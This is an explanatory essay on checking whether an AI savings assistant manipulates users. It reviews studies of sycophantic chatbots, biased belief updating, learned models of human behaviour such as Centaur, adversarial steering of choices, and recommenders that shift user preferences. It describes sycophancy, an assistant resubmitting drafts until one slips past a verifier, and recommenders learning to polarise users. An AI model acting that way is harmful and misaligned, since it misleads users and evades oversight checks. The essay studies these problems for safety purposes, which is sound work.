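In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran the model with 50-round conversations. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, 44.5% of unwarned users became deluded, while the rate for warned users stayed below 0.2% throughout. Konigsberg then added a friend who talks to the user afterwards. The friends of warned users ended up almost as far from the baseline as the friends of unwarned users, and Konigsberg attributes this to a hidden bias that warned users pass on. But the baseline is a user who has talked to an impartial bot and probably learned the truth. A warned user who sensibly learned nothing from a sycophantic bot has nothing useful to tell a friend, and this measure treats the friend's lack of information as bias passed on by the user.

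In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how a chatbot's selection of examples affects people's beliefs. They first proved that if a chatbot draws its examples from the hypothesis a user has stated, the average belief across users doesn't change, but individual users grow more and more confident in the hypothesis they stated. They then asked 557 participants to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 over three rounds with a chatbot that supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even.

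Among participants who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence in their guesses fell by 56.8 points out of 100. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. Results were similar when the chatbot was instructed to confirm people's guesses, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points. When it was instructed to contradict their guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly more than with the confirming chatbot. These results support the selection mechanism, but the task took about five minutes and had low stakes, so they don't show that people spiral to near-certainty.

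It's unclear which value of $s$ describes real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that this test found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that the chatbot abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Since $s$ is the probability of a reply chosen purely to please, the lower figure may be the better estimate, though the model still predicts extra spirals at that rate.

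*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations from people who reported psychological harm. The chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of its messages, for example by suggesting that their idea was worth billions. The model of Chandra and colleagues can't represent such praise, because it isn't a fact about the question under discussion. The bot in their model also never changes its outlook, whereas *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models false beliefs that user and chatbot amplify in each other. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) claims to have found a way to restore accurate beliefs after a spiral, but the result is for a mathematical model and has not been tested on people.

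### How people depart from Bayes' rule

In 1980, the economist David Grether proposed a way to measure how far people follow Bayes' rule. It gives separate weights to what someone believed before and to the new evidence:

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = a\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\,\log\frac{q_1(o)}{q_0(o)}.$$

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has $a = b = 1$. A person gives too little weight to their earlier belief if $a$ is below 1, and too little weight to the evidence if $b$ is below 1. Experimenters can estimate both weights when they control the evidence, for instance by drawing coloured chips from bags whose contents the participants know.

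Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of such experiments concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias." But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that the experiments had left out weak evidence. The review's appendix lists over 500 experimental treatments with simple two-way signals, and the signal was right at least 60% of the time in all of them.

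In one experiment, 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths. Each participant started at 50%, so a signal that is right with probability $p$ should have moved them to $p$. They moved too little when $p$ was at least 2/3 and too far when it was below 3/5, treating very weak signals as if they were twice as strong. If $S$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average response was roughly $0.88\,S^{0.76}$, with the switch from overreaction to underreaction at $p = 0.64$. People with more experience of the task made smaller errors in both directions.

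This matters for the savings assistant because the evidence in a chat is often weak. Suppose that, under Bayes' rule, a sentence should move a user's credence in fund A from 0.50 to 0.54. A verifier that assumes users follow Bayes' rule, and treats credence as the chance of choosing A, would pass the sentence because 0.54 is below the limit of 0.55. On the fitted curve, the average participant would reach about 0.554, so the sentence should fail.

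The bound from Ville's inequality also changes. If the user gives their earlier belief full weight and multiplies the strength of all evidence by $b$, the chance that a false claim's odds ever grow by a factor of $k$ is at most $k^{-1/b}$. For a rise from 50% to 99%, $k$ is 99, so the chance is at most 1 in 9,801 if $b = 1/2$ and at most about 1 in 10 if $b = 2$.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how robust people can be to sycophancy. This bound does not hold in general, because someone who updates less on each piece of evidence needs more of it to become deluded. If a user in their simulation gave each fact half as much weight, they would need 23 more facts for the false answer than against it, instead of 12. A user who ignored the chatbot altogether would never spiral into delusion, but would also learn nothing from it.

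It is unclear how far overreaction builds up over a conversation. Augenblick and colleagues found that people underreact to the number of signals, so a hundred weak messages probably don't have a hundred times the exaggerated effect of one. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point to a similar failure with rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and two independent signals each multiply its odds by 10, the chance rises to about 50%, but people fail to recognise that two weak signals can add up to such strong evidence. The rule for combining signals, which makes Bayesian models convenient, is therefore one of the parts of those models that people follow least well.

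Outside the laboratory, nobody knows exactly how strong each piece of evidence is. Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test that doesn't need this information. It uses the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs should move only as much as their uncertainty falls, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c'-c)^2\right] = c(1-c) - \mathbb{E}\left[c'(1-c')\right].$$

The left side is movement and the right side is the reduction in uncertainty. Someone who starts at 50% has an initial uncertainty of 0.25, so the squared changes in their credence should add up to no more than 0.25 on average, even if they end up certain. If their credence keeps swinging between 50% and 70%, each swing adds 0.04, and after seven swings it has moved more than a Bayesian's should on average.

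Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler applied this test to over 5 million transactions in sports betting and 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news about it was usually weak, and too little when the outcome was near and news was stronger. Market prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so they don't directly measure anyone's beliefs, but the pattern matches the experiment.

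The test can detect a wrong model of the source as well as wrong arithmetic. If a user goes from 50% to just over 99% through twelve confirmations in a row, their total movement is only about 0.03, while their uncertainty falls by about 0.24. A group of such users would appear to underreact, even though each applies Bayes' rule correctly to evidence that a sycophantic bot has selected.

Whether people overreact or underreact also depends on the task. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that people mostly overreact when they forecast economic variables, but mostly underreact when they infer which of several states is true. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* traces both errors to limited attention, and in its model the pattern for weak and strong evidence can fail when people neglect several features of a problem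 at once. So a verifier can't simply measure $b$ in an experiment with coloured chips and apply it to a conversation about pensions.

### Almost any change of mind can count as Bayesian

The experiments can find departures from Bayes' rule because the experimenters set the probabilities. In a conversation, the probabilities $q_1$ and $q_0$ exist only in the user's head, so an observer who sees only the change in belief can't tell an irrational user from a rational one with unusual assumptions.

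Suppose someone's credence that fund A is the better fund rises from 0.50 to 0.90 after they read a pun about it. If they thought the pun was nine times as likely to appear if A is the better fund as if it isn't, they followed Bayes' rule exactly. An observer can find a ratio like this for any change between credences strictly between 0 and 1, including each step of a longer conversation.

The same freedom can explain people who move in opposite directions. Suppose the assistant recommends fund A to two readers who both follow Bayes' rule and start with a probability of 0.50 that A is the better fund. One thinks the provider recommends the better fund 80% of the time, so their probability rises to 0.80. The other thinks the provider earns more from the worse fund and recommends that one 80% of the time, so their probability falls to 0.20.

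Alan Jern and colleagues argued in 2014 that such polarisation is not always irrational. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* describes a case studied by Cook and Lewandowsky, in which scientific information about climate change made liberals more convinced of it and conservatives less. Conservatives who regard the information as fraudulent may take the supposed need for fraud as evidence against climate change. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) similarly argue that shared evidence can rationally divide people whose background assumptions differ, and that effective persuasion aligns those assumptions. They find support for this in 3,051 online debates.

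Persuasion offers just as much freedom. Little begins with a sender who only wants the receiver to act in a certain way and can send any message at no cost. A rational receiver ignores such a sender, so persuasion is impossible. Little then reviews five changes to this setting, each of which makes persuasion possible:

- Some messages cost less for senders with good news.
- The sender and receiver have partly shared interests.
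- The receiver can check the message.
- The sender cares about their reputation.
- The sender can commit to a strategy in advance.

Someone who sees a successful advertisement can therefore usually find a rational account of it afterwards.

A proof that covers "all Bayesian users" may therefore cover almost any reaction to any text. The guarantee becomes vacuous if the verifier puts every combination of priors and likelihoods into the set $\mathcal{K}$. Fixing them allows a useful proof, but the verifier then needs evidence that users really hold those beliefs about the source. Researchers can ask people how often they think the assistant recommends the worse fund, or fit the numbers to behaviour, as with any other learned model. Either way, the measurements narrow down what a user may do, and assuming that users are Bayesian narrows it very little further.

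### Changes that are not changes of belief

A Bayesian model assumes that the user always updates on evidence by Bayes' rule. An AI system can mislead such a user about the evidence, but it can't tire them out, frighten them or make them forget what they read yesterday. The model therefore leaves out much of what a rule against manipulation is meant to forbid. A commenter under *bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection, saying that AI systems arguing before a human judge might cause the judge to do something other than Bayesian updating. The commenter also notes that the framework requires someone to list the possible states of the world in advance. But a conversation can introduce a possibility the user hadn't considered, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much credence to move to it.

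The most important omission from these models is change in people's preferences. Little's model gives the receiver the same utility function throughout, so a message can change what they do only by changing what they believe. Chandra and colleagues model only beliefs and acknowledge that their account doesn't cover effects such as withdrawing from friends or spending excessive time with the chatbot.

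Suppose the savings assistant spends a month describing how exciting it is to follow a volatile fund. The user's beliefs about the funds' fees, risks and returns don't change, so every limit on false beliefs is still met. But the assistant's descriptions make the user care more about excitement, which raises their chance of choosing fund A from 0.50 to 0.60, twice the change the rule allows.

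## Learned models of human behaviour and the test of adequacy

A developer can train a model on records of what people did without a theory of why that user came to care about excitement. The model can reproduce any regularity in those records, whether the cause is a belief, a desire or fatigue. But nobody wrote down the model's assumptions, so the developer has to judge it by testing it, and the usual tests don't establish enough for a proof.

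### What a proof needs from a learned model

Let $K$ be the learned model and $K^*$ the true rule by which people respond to the savings assistant. $K$ is adequate for a proof if there is a known, small $\eta$ such that

$$\max_{E}\,\bigl|K(E \mid h,o) - K^*(E \mid h,o)\bigr| \le \eta$$

for every output $o$ the assistant might choose and every state $h$ that a user in the class $C$ might be in. $E$ can be any event, such as "the user now prefers fund A", so the condition limits the model's worst error about anything.

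These errors accumulate over long interactions. Suppose the verifier proves that a violation has probability at most $\delta$ under $K$, and the baseline is known. Over $T$ exchanges, the real probability of a violation is then at most

$$\delta + 1 - (1-\eta)^T.$$

With $\eta$ at 0.001, the 1,000 exchanges considered earlier add 0.63 to $\delta$.

Average accuracy on past data is a much weaker property. If $K$ misjudges one text in 1,000 by 0.30 and gets the rest exactly right, its average error is 0.0003. But if an assistant sends that one text to everybody, $K$ is off by 0.30 every time. More generally, if a new assistant uses some texts up to $M$ times as often as they occur in the old data, the average error can grow by a factor of $M$. For texts that never occurred in the data, the old average gives no bound on the error.

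An assistant that searches for texts that pass will find ones whose effect the model underestimates. Suppose every draft it could write would raise the reader's chance of choosing A by 0.08, which breaks the limit of 0.05. The model's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.02. A single draft then passes about 7% of the time. If the assistant submits 50 drafts and the errors are independent, at least one passes 97% of the time, and the reader sees that draft.

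### Centaur

The best-known general model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text to create Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in the session.

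The score in the table is the negative log-likelihood. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the response a person made, averaged over responses. Lower scores are better. The specialised models are existing psychological models of particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
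| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A three-option version of a familiar two-option task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For new participants, Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64 for the choice the person made, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur scored better than these models in all but one experiment.

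These are good results, but the kind of error that matters to the savings provider barely changes the score. Suppose a learned model predicts 0.53 for the disputed sentence when 0.58 is right. That mistake decides whether the text passes, yet it worsens the model's score on that choice by only about 0.005. Centaur's average lead over the specialised models is 0.13, about 25 times as large. If the sentence appears in one conversation out of 50, the mistake worsens the average score by only 0.0001.

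Psych-101 is also mostly about learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues list social psychology among the fields they still want to add. Its participants come mainly from Western, educated and rich populations, and the transcripts generally leave out personal details such as age and personality. A model's high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that it can predict how a particular saver will react to a persuasive text.

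### Does Centaur use the task?

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict many of them from the preceding ones without using information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from such sequences. In some experiments, Centaur beat those models even without a description of the task. In others, it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the choice history.

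Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they removed everything but the string of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, Centaur kept predicting what people had chosen and beat the specialised models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions.

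The J test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people whose choices Centaur was predicting never received its instruction. The transcript showed them pressing other keys, so a good predictor of their choices should have ignored the instruction. Centaur's predictions were significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original prompt, so it uses some of the text. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that four tasks don't refute the broader research programme, but that the result shifts the burden of proof.

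A much larger test followed in August 2026. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. Across 27 experiments, they replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, but kept the history of choices. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance. Choice history alone therefore can't explain these models' performance, although they are smaller relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself.

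The results on unfamiliar experiments are less encouraging. The scores of eight comparable models differed by at most 0.028 on Psych-101, but by up to 0.244 on 18 experiments from outside the training data. On familiar experiments, all fourteen models beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did on the unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet call predictions beyond the training paradigms "unvalidated". So a savings provider could have two models that score equally well on last year's conversations but make different predictions about a new kind of message.

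The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study before the article appeared. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an enlarged team, is relevant to the dispute but does not directly address the criticisms. On new tasks outside its training data, Centaur matched human behaviour better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. This supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but the result is again an average.

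### What the model does not rule out

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a *Science* news story, they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. With the right prompt, it also responded in a supposed 1 millisecond.

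Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur could probably learn to reproduce data in which people remember long lists better than short ones, which no serious theory of cognition allows. They conclude that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that hidden regularities in the dataset may account for part of Centaur's success.

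Much of this debate is about whether Centaur explains the mind. A verifier can do without that explanation but has to know what people can't do, such as move faster than a certain speed on foot. A model that could fit almost any data is little help with this, because it rules out almost no behaviour.

### Prediction and simulation

When researchers test Centaur on past data, they usually give it a participant's real choices so far and have it predict the next one. A verifier has no real choices to supply for a conversation that hasn't happened, so it has to feed the model's own predictions back in. An error in predicting the user's reaction in the first week then becomes part of the user's simulated state in the second.

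*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can predict a person's choices well and still fail to reproduce their behaviour. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials, the odds swap. A model that repeats the player's previous choice predicts most of an adaptive player's choices correctly, because the player rarely switches. But when the same model plays by itself, it tends to stay with the option that was better before the swap.

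Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but adapted less when it played by itself, and in some runs it never switched. Namazova and colleagues used data from a standard learning model for this task instead of human data. They used human data for a second task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted these choices about as well as the specialised model, but when it played by itself, its exploration did not depend on the number of remaining choices in the way people's does.

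Binz and colleagues had already tested Centaur on a version of that second task in 2025 and reported that it behaved much like people. It earned 54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78 for human participants, and explored to a similar degree. Both findings can be true because similar totals can come from different sequences of choices. Matching people on one summary number is therefore not enough for a rule about where a user ends up after $T$ exchanges.

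### Language models as simulated people

Many developers skip the special training and give an ordinary language model a description of a person to imitate. In a project summarised in *The AI interviewer*, Park and colleagues built over 1,000 such "digital twins" from interviews with real people. The twins reproduced those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, nearly as reliably as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

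Binz and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of this idea on choices in experiments. Their new dataset, Psych-201, has about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They gave language models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. This hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The same was true even in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

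The results don't necessarily conflict. An interview provides much more information than a list of attributes, and a survey may cover opinions that the person already expressed in the interview. The savings provider's situation is probably closer to that of the second study, since it knows its customers' ages and account balances but hasn't interviewed them.

A simulation can also predict a population's totals correctly while getting many individuals wrong. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 real savers choose fund A, and so do 600 of their simulated counterparts. If the simulation assigns those choices at random, it will match about 52% of the individuals. The correct total may be enough to forecast demand for the fund, but it can't support a guarantee for every user.

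Chat assistants are also worse stand-ins for people than the base models they are built from. Binz and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training to follow instructions reduced human-likeness by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training to reason reduced it by 0.14. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became more human-like. More predictable output doesn't explain the whole loss, because the models' most likely answers also matched people's less often after post-training.

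The losses were largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human heuristics and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, simulated readers may lack the weaknesses that a manipulative text exploits. The assistant's sentence about what most savers chose might sway a real reader but not a simulated one.

These experiments don't measure whether persuasive texts change simulated readers' views as much as real readers' views. To find out, a provider would have to show the same texts to both groups and compare the changes. The texts should include some that the assistant selected because they passed when tested on simulated readers, since the simulation is most likely to be wrong about those.

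### Separating preferences from errors

Even a perfect model of what people do may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. For a saver who always chooses fund A, two explanations are:

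- The saver wants A and always chooses what they want.
- The saver wants B and always chooses the opposite of what they want.

More observations can't separate these explanations, because they predict the same choice every time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the length of the description. An account in which the person is perfectly rational and wants whatever they do is also about as simple as any, and it leaves no room for mistakes.

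Progress therefore requires an assumption about how people err. A common one is that they choose better options more often, with random mistakes:

$$\Pr(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_A-u_B)}}, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values of the funds to the saver, and $\beta$ describes how consistently the saver picks the one they value more. If a saver chooses A 60% of the time, then $\beta(u_A-u_B)$ is about 0.41, so the saver prefers A. The assumption rules out the contrary saver, but it doesn't distinguish a strong preference with careless choices from a weak preference with careful ones. It also fails if the errors are systematic. If the sentence about other savers biases the saver towards A, the formula includes that bias in the preference.

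How much a verifier needs to know about what people want depends on the rule. If a rule caps the probability of a choice at 0.05 above its probability on the neutral page, the verifier can apply it without knowing what anyone really wants. A rule against exploiting people's mistakes requires a definition of a mistake, which can't be derived from behaviour alone.

### From predicting choices to steering them

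A model can be good enough to influence people even if it is useless for a proof. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan demonstrated this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first towards a chosen pattern of behaviour. Finally, they let the adversary interact with real people.

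In one experiment, people chose between two options over 100 trials. The adversary controlled when each option gave a reward, but had to assign both the same number of rewards. By timing the rewards, it got people to choose its target option about 70% of the time. In another experiment, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols, and people made about a quarter more errors than with a random order. In a third experiment, which used a game of trust, the adversary learned to serve different goals, such as maximising its own earnings or equalising the players' earnings.

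These were short games with low stakes, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about savings decisions. But the model only had to be right about the sequences the adversary chose, whereas a proof would have required it to be right about every sequence.

Similar transfer occurs in vision. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes computed to fool neural networks also shift people's judgements, though far less than they shift the networks' outputs. An optimiser can therefore use a model to influence people even when the model greatly overestimates the effect.

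In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should put more effort into AI designs that work without human models. They use the term broadly, to include systems that learn from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval. A system that has learned little about people is further from being able to manipulate them. They also argue that human models make audits less independent. If a system has optimised its designs for human approval, a reviewer's approval is weaker evidence that the designs are good. The savings provider has the same problem if it trains the assistant on $K$ and then verifies it with $K$.

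Predicting people's choices is a different task from manipulating them. Centaur estimates what a person will choose next, but it has no aim and doesn't select what the person sees. However, Dezfouli and colleagues used a predictor for manipulation by adding a search to it. Protecting users therefore depends on controlling who can run that search. A provider can keep $K$ away from the assistant and return only a verdict on each draft, but it must also limit the number of drafts, because the assistant in the earlier example needed only 50 verdicts to get a forbidden text through.

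Another objection is that avoiding human models would also rule out much human oversight, because a supervised system is likely to learn about its supervisors in order to satisfy them. That oversight could make the system much safer. The provider of the savings assistant can hardly avoid human models anyway, because a language model trained on human writing has already learned a great deal about people before the provider builds a verifier.

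## Estimating and penalising preference shifts in recommender systems

Dezfouli and colleagues built their adversary to steer people, but a recommender system, which chooses the articles, videos or products that each user sees, can learn to do so even when its developers optimise it only for clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by getting better at prediction or by changing its users to make them easier to predict.

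Whether a recommender learns to change its users depends partly on how far into the future its training rewards extend. A recommender rewarded only for the next click gains nothing from a change that would bring more clicks next week. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users "hidden" in this case, and they showed how easily a developer can reveal it by accident. In their simulated news service, seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Krueger and colleagues added an outer training loop that repeatedly replaced the worst of 20 recommenders with copies of the best. Accuracy improved, but users' interests also changed faster and further, even though the recommenders still had to maximise the same score. Moving recommenders between groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused, solved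 the problem in simpler tests but not in the news service.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the incentive along a causal path in which a recommendation changes the user's opinions, the new opinions change later clicks, and those clicks bring reward. They simulated users who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan. They then trained a recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed left-wing ones.

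One simulated user began by clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. Suppose that showing ten right-wing articles first raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed. Those ten would get about one click and the 20 left-wing articles that follow would get 15, for a total of about 16.

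Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so their experiment shows only that a recommender trained this way learns to exploit such an effect. A simple policy that didn't exploit it earned similar rewards, but the recommender still learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it. A developer therefore can't assume that manipulation will appear only when it earns much more reward than the alternatives.

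### From clicks to preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting these shifts before a recommender reaches any users. Earlier simulations relied on handwritten rules for how preferences change, but this method learns the rules from records of what users saw and chose. If the savings provider added a news feed to its app, it would apply the method in five steps.

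1. **Describe preferences as a vector.** The vector $u_t$ holds the user's preferences at time $t$, and each article is a vector $x_t$ of its features. The article's value to the user is $u_t^{\top}x_t$, the sum of the products of matching entries. If a user's interest is 0.5 in fees and 0.3 in market drama, an article purely about fees has a value of 0.5.
2. **Assume a choice model.** The recommender shows a slate $s_t$, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. The probability of picking an item is proportional to $e^{\beta u_t^{\top}x}$, the same assumption of random mistakes as in the earlier formula for a saver choosing between funds A and B.
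3. **Allow for a hidden state.** The user's internal state $z_t$ contains their preferences and anything else that affects their later behaviour, such as what they expect the feed to show next. It corresponds to the human state $h$. The next state depends on the present one and on the slate, but Carroll and colleagues don't write down how.
4. **Train a network on past slates and clicks.** From a user's history, the network produces a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice model converts this into a probability for each item on the next slate. Training adjusts the network until the items that people really picked get high probabilities. The network never receives a record of anyone's preferences.
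5. **Roll the model forward under a new recommender.** The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender produces a slate, and the model draws a simulated choice. That choice joins the history, and the cycle repeats. The average over many runs is a forecast of preferences under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

After a year on the platform, a user's preferences have already changed under the old recommender. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer the user's initial preferences from later clicks. A roll-out can then start from those preferences and estimate what the user would prefer now if they had used a different recommender all along.

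### Two reference paths and a distance

To judge a forecast, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe shifts", meaning paths that they trust not to be especially harmful. They use two:

- **Initial preferences.** The user's preferences stay at $u_0$ throughout, so any movement counts as a departure. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude, since people often change what they like without being manipulated.
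- **Natural shifts.** The user's preferences follow the path they would take under a recommender that shows random content. Ideally, the comparison would be with a user who could see all content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Random content is a practical substitute, because it at least removes the recommender's influence over what comes next.

Either path can serve as the baseline $b$, though whether either is the right one depends on which changes ought to count as violations. The distance from a safe path is

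$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item that the user picks under recommender $\pi$. It measures how much of the user's engagement exists only because their preferences have left the safe path.

Suppose a user of the savings app starts with an interest of 0.5 in fees and 0.3 in market drama. One possible feed shows only drama, and the user reads one article a week. The table gives each article's value according to the preferences on each path.

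| Week | Preferences under the drama feed | Initial preferences | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The drama feed has a distance of 0.9 from initial preferences and 0.6 from natural shifts. Another feed shows only articles about fees. The user's interest in fees stays at 0.5 on every path, so this feed's total engagement is 1.5 and its distance is zero on both measures. A short-sighted recommender would begin with fees, because the user's initial interest is 0.5 in fees and 0.3 in drama. One trained for long-run engagement would choose drama, because its total engagement is 1.8.

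Carroll and colleagues discourage this by subtracting both distances from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Each distance is itself a difference between two engagement totals, so the penalised objective comes to

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,E_{\text{current}}+\nu_1E_{\text{initial}}+\nu_2E_{\text{natural}},$$

where each $E$ is the total value of the chosen items under one set of preferences. When both weights are 1/3, the three totals count equally, as they do in the experiments. The drama feed then scores 3.9 before division by three and the fees feed scores 4.5, so the penalised recommender chooses fees.

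A penalty needs a model of how preferences change. According to *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), adding a penalty for harm may leave the best policy unchanged if the recommender ignores preference shifts.

However, $D$ has weaknesses as a specification. It covers only what the user picks. If the articles about fees also raised the user's interest in drama to 0.9, the distance would still be zero as long as the user kept reading about fees, even if they then moved their savings to the more volatile fund. $D$ can also be negative when users care less about what they read than they would have on the safe path, so a week of low interest can offset a week of high interest. Finally, a recommender can make up for the penalty on a large shift with enough engagement, whereas the verifier's requirement caps the probability of any shift beyond $\varepsilon$.

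### Results with simulated users

All users in these experiments were simulated, because Carroll and colleagues needed to check their estimates against users' true preferences, which no dataset of real people contains. In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle, and most users start near 130°. Users with preferences near 80° and especially 270° choose more consistently, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect to be easier to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that manipulating users would increase engagement.

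With random content, most users drifted towards 80°. The recommender trained for long-run engagement drove them to the other side of the circle instead, and the short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. The table gives the average scores when Carroll and colleagues used the true rules of preference change for both training and evaluation.

| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural shifts | Sum |
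|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one. Adding the penalty raised its score from 6.33 to 16.05, and the short-sighted recommender's score was 40% below that.

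The penalised recommender was trained to maximise exactly this sum, so the rise shows only that the training worked, not that the sum measures anything worth protecting. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slightly lower, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. Subtracting one column from another gives the distances. For the long-run recommender, the distance from natural shifts fell from 8.58 to 0.71. The distance from initial preferences fell from 7.57 to −0.93, so negative values do occur in practice.

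A real developer wouldn't know the true rules, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with the learned model. They trained long-run recommenders on users simulated by the model and evaluated them under the true rules. The penalty raised the score from 3.36 to 15.52, nearly as high as in the earlier test.

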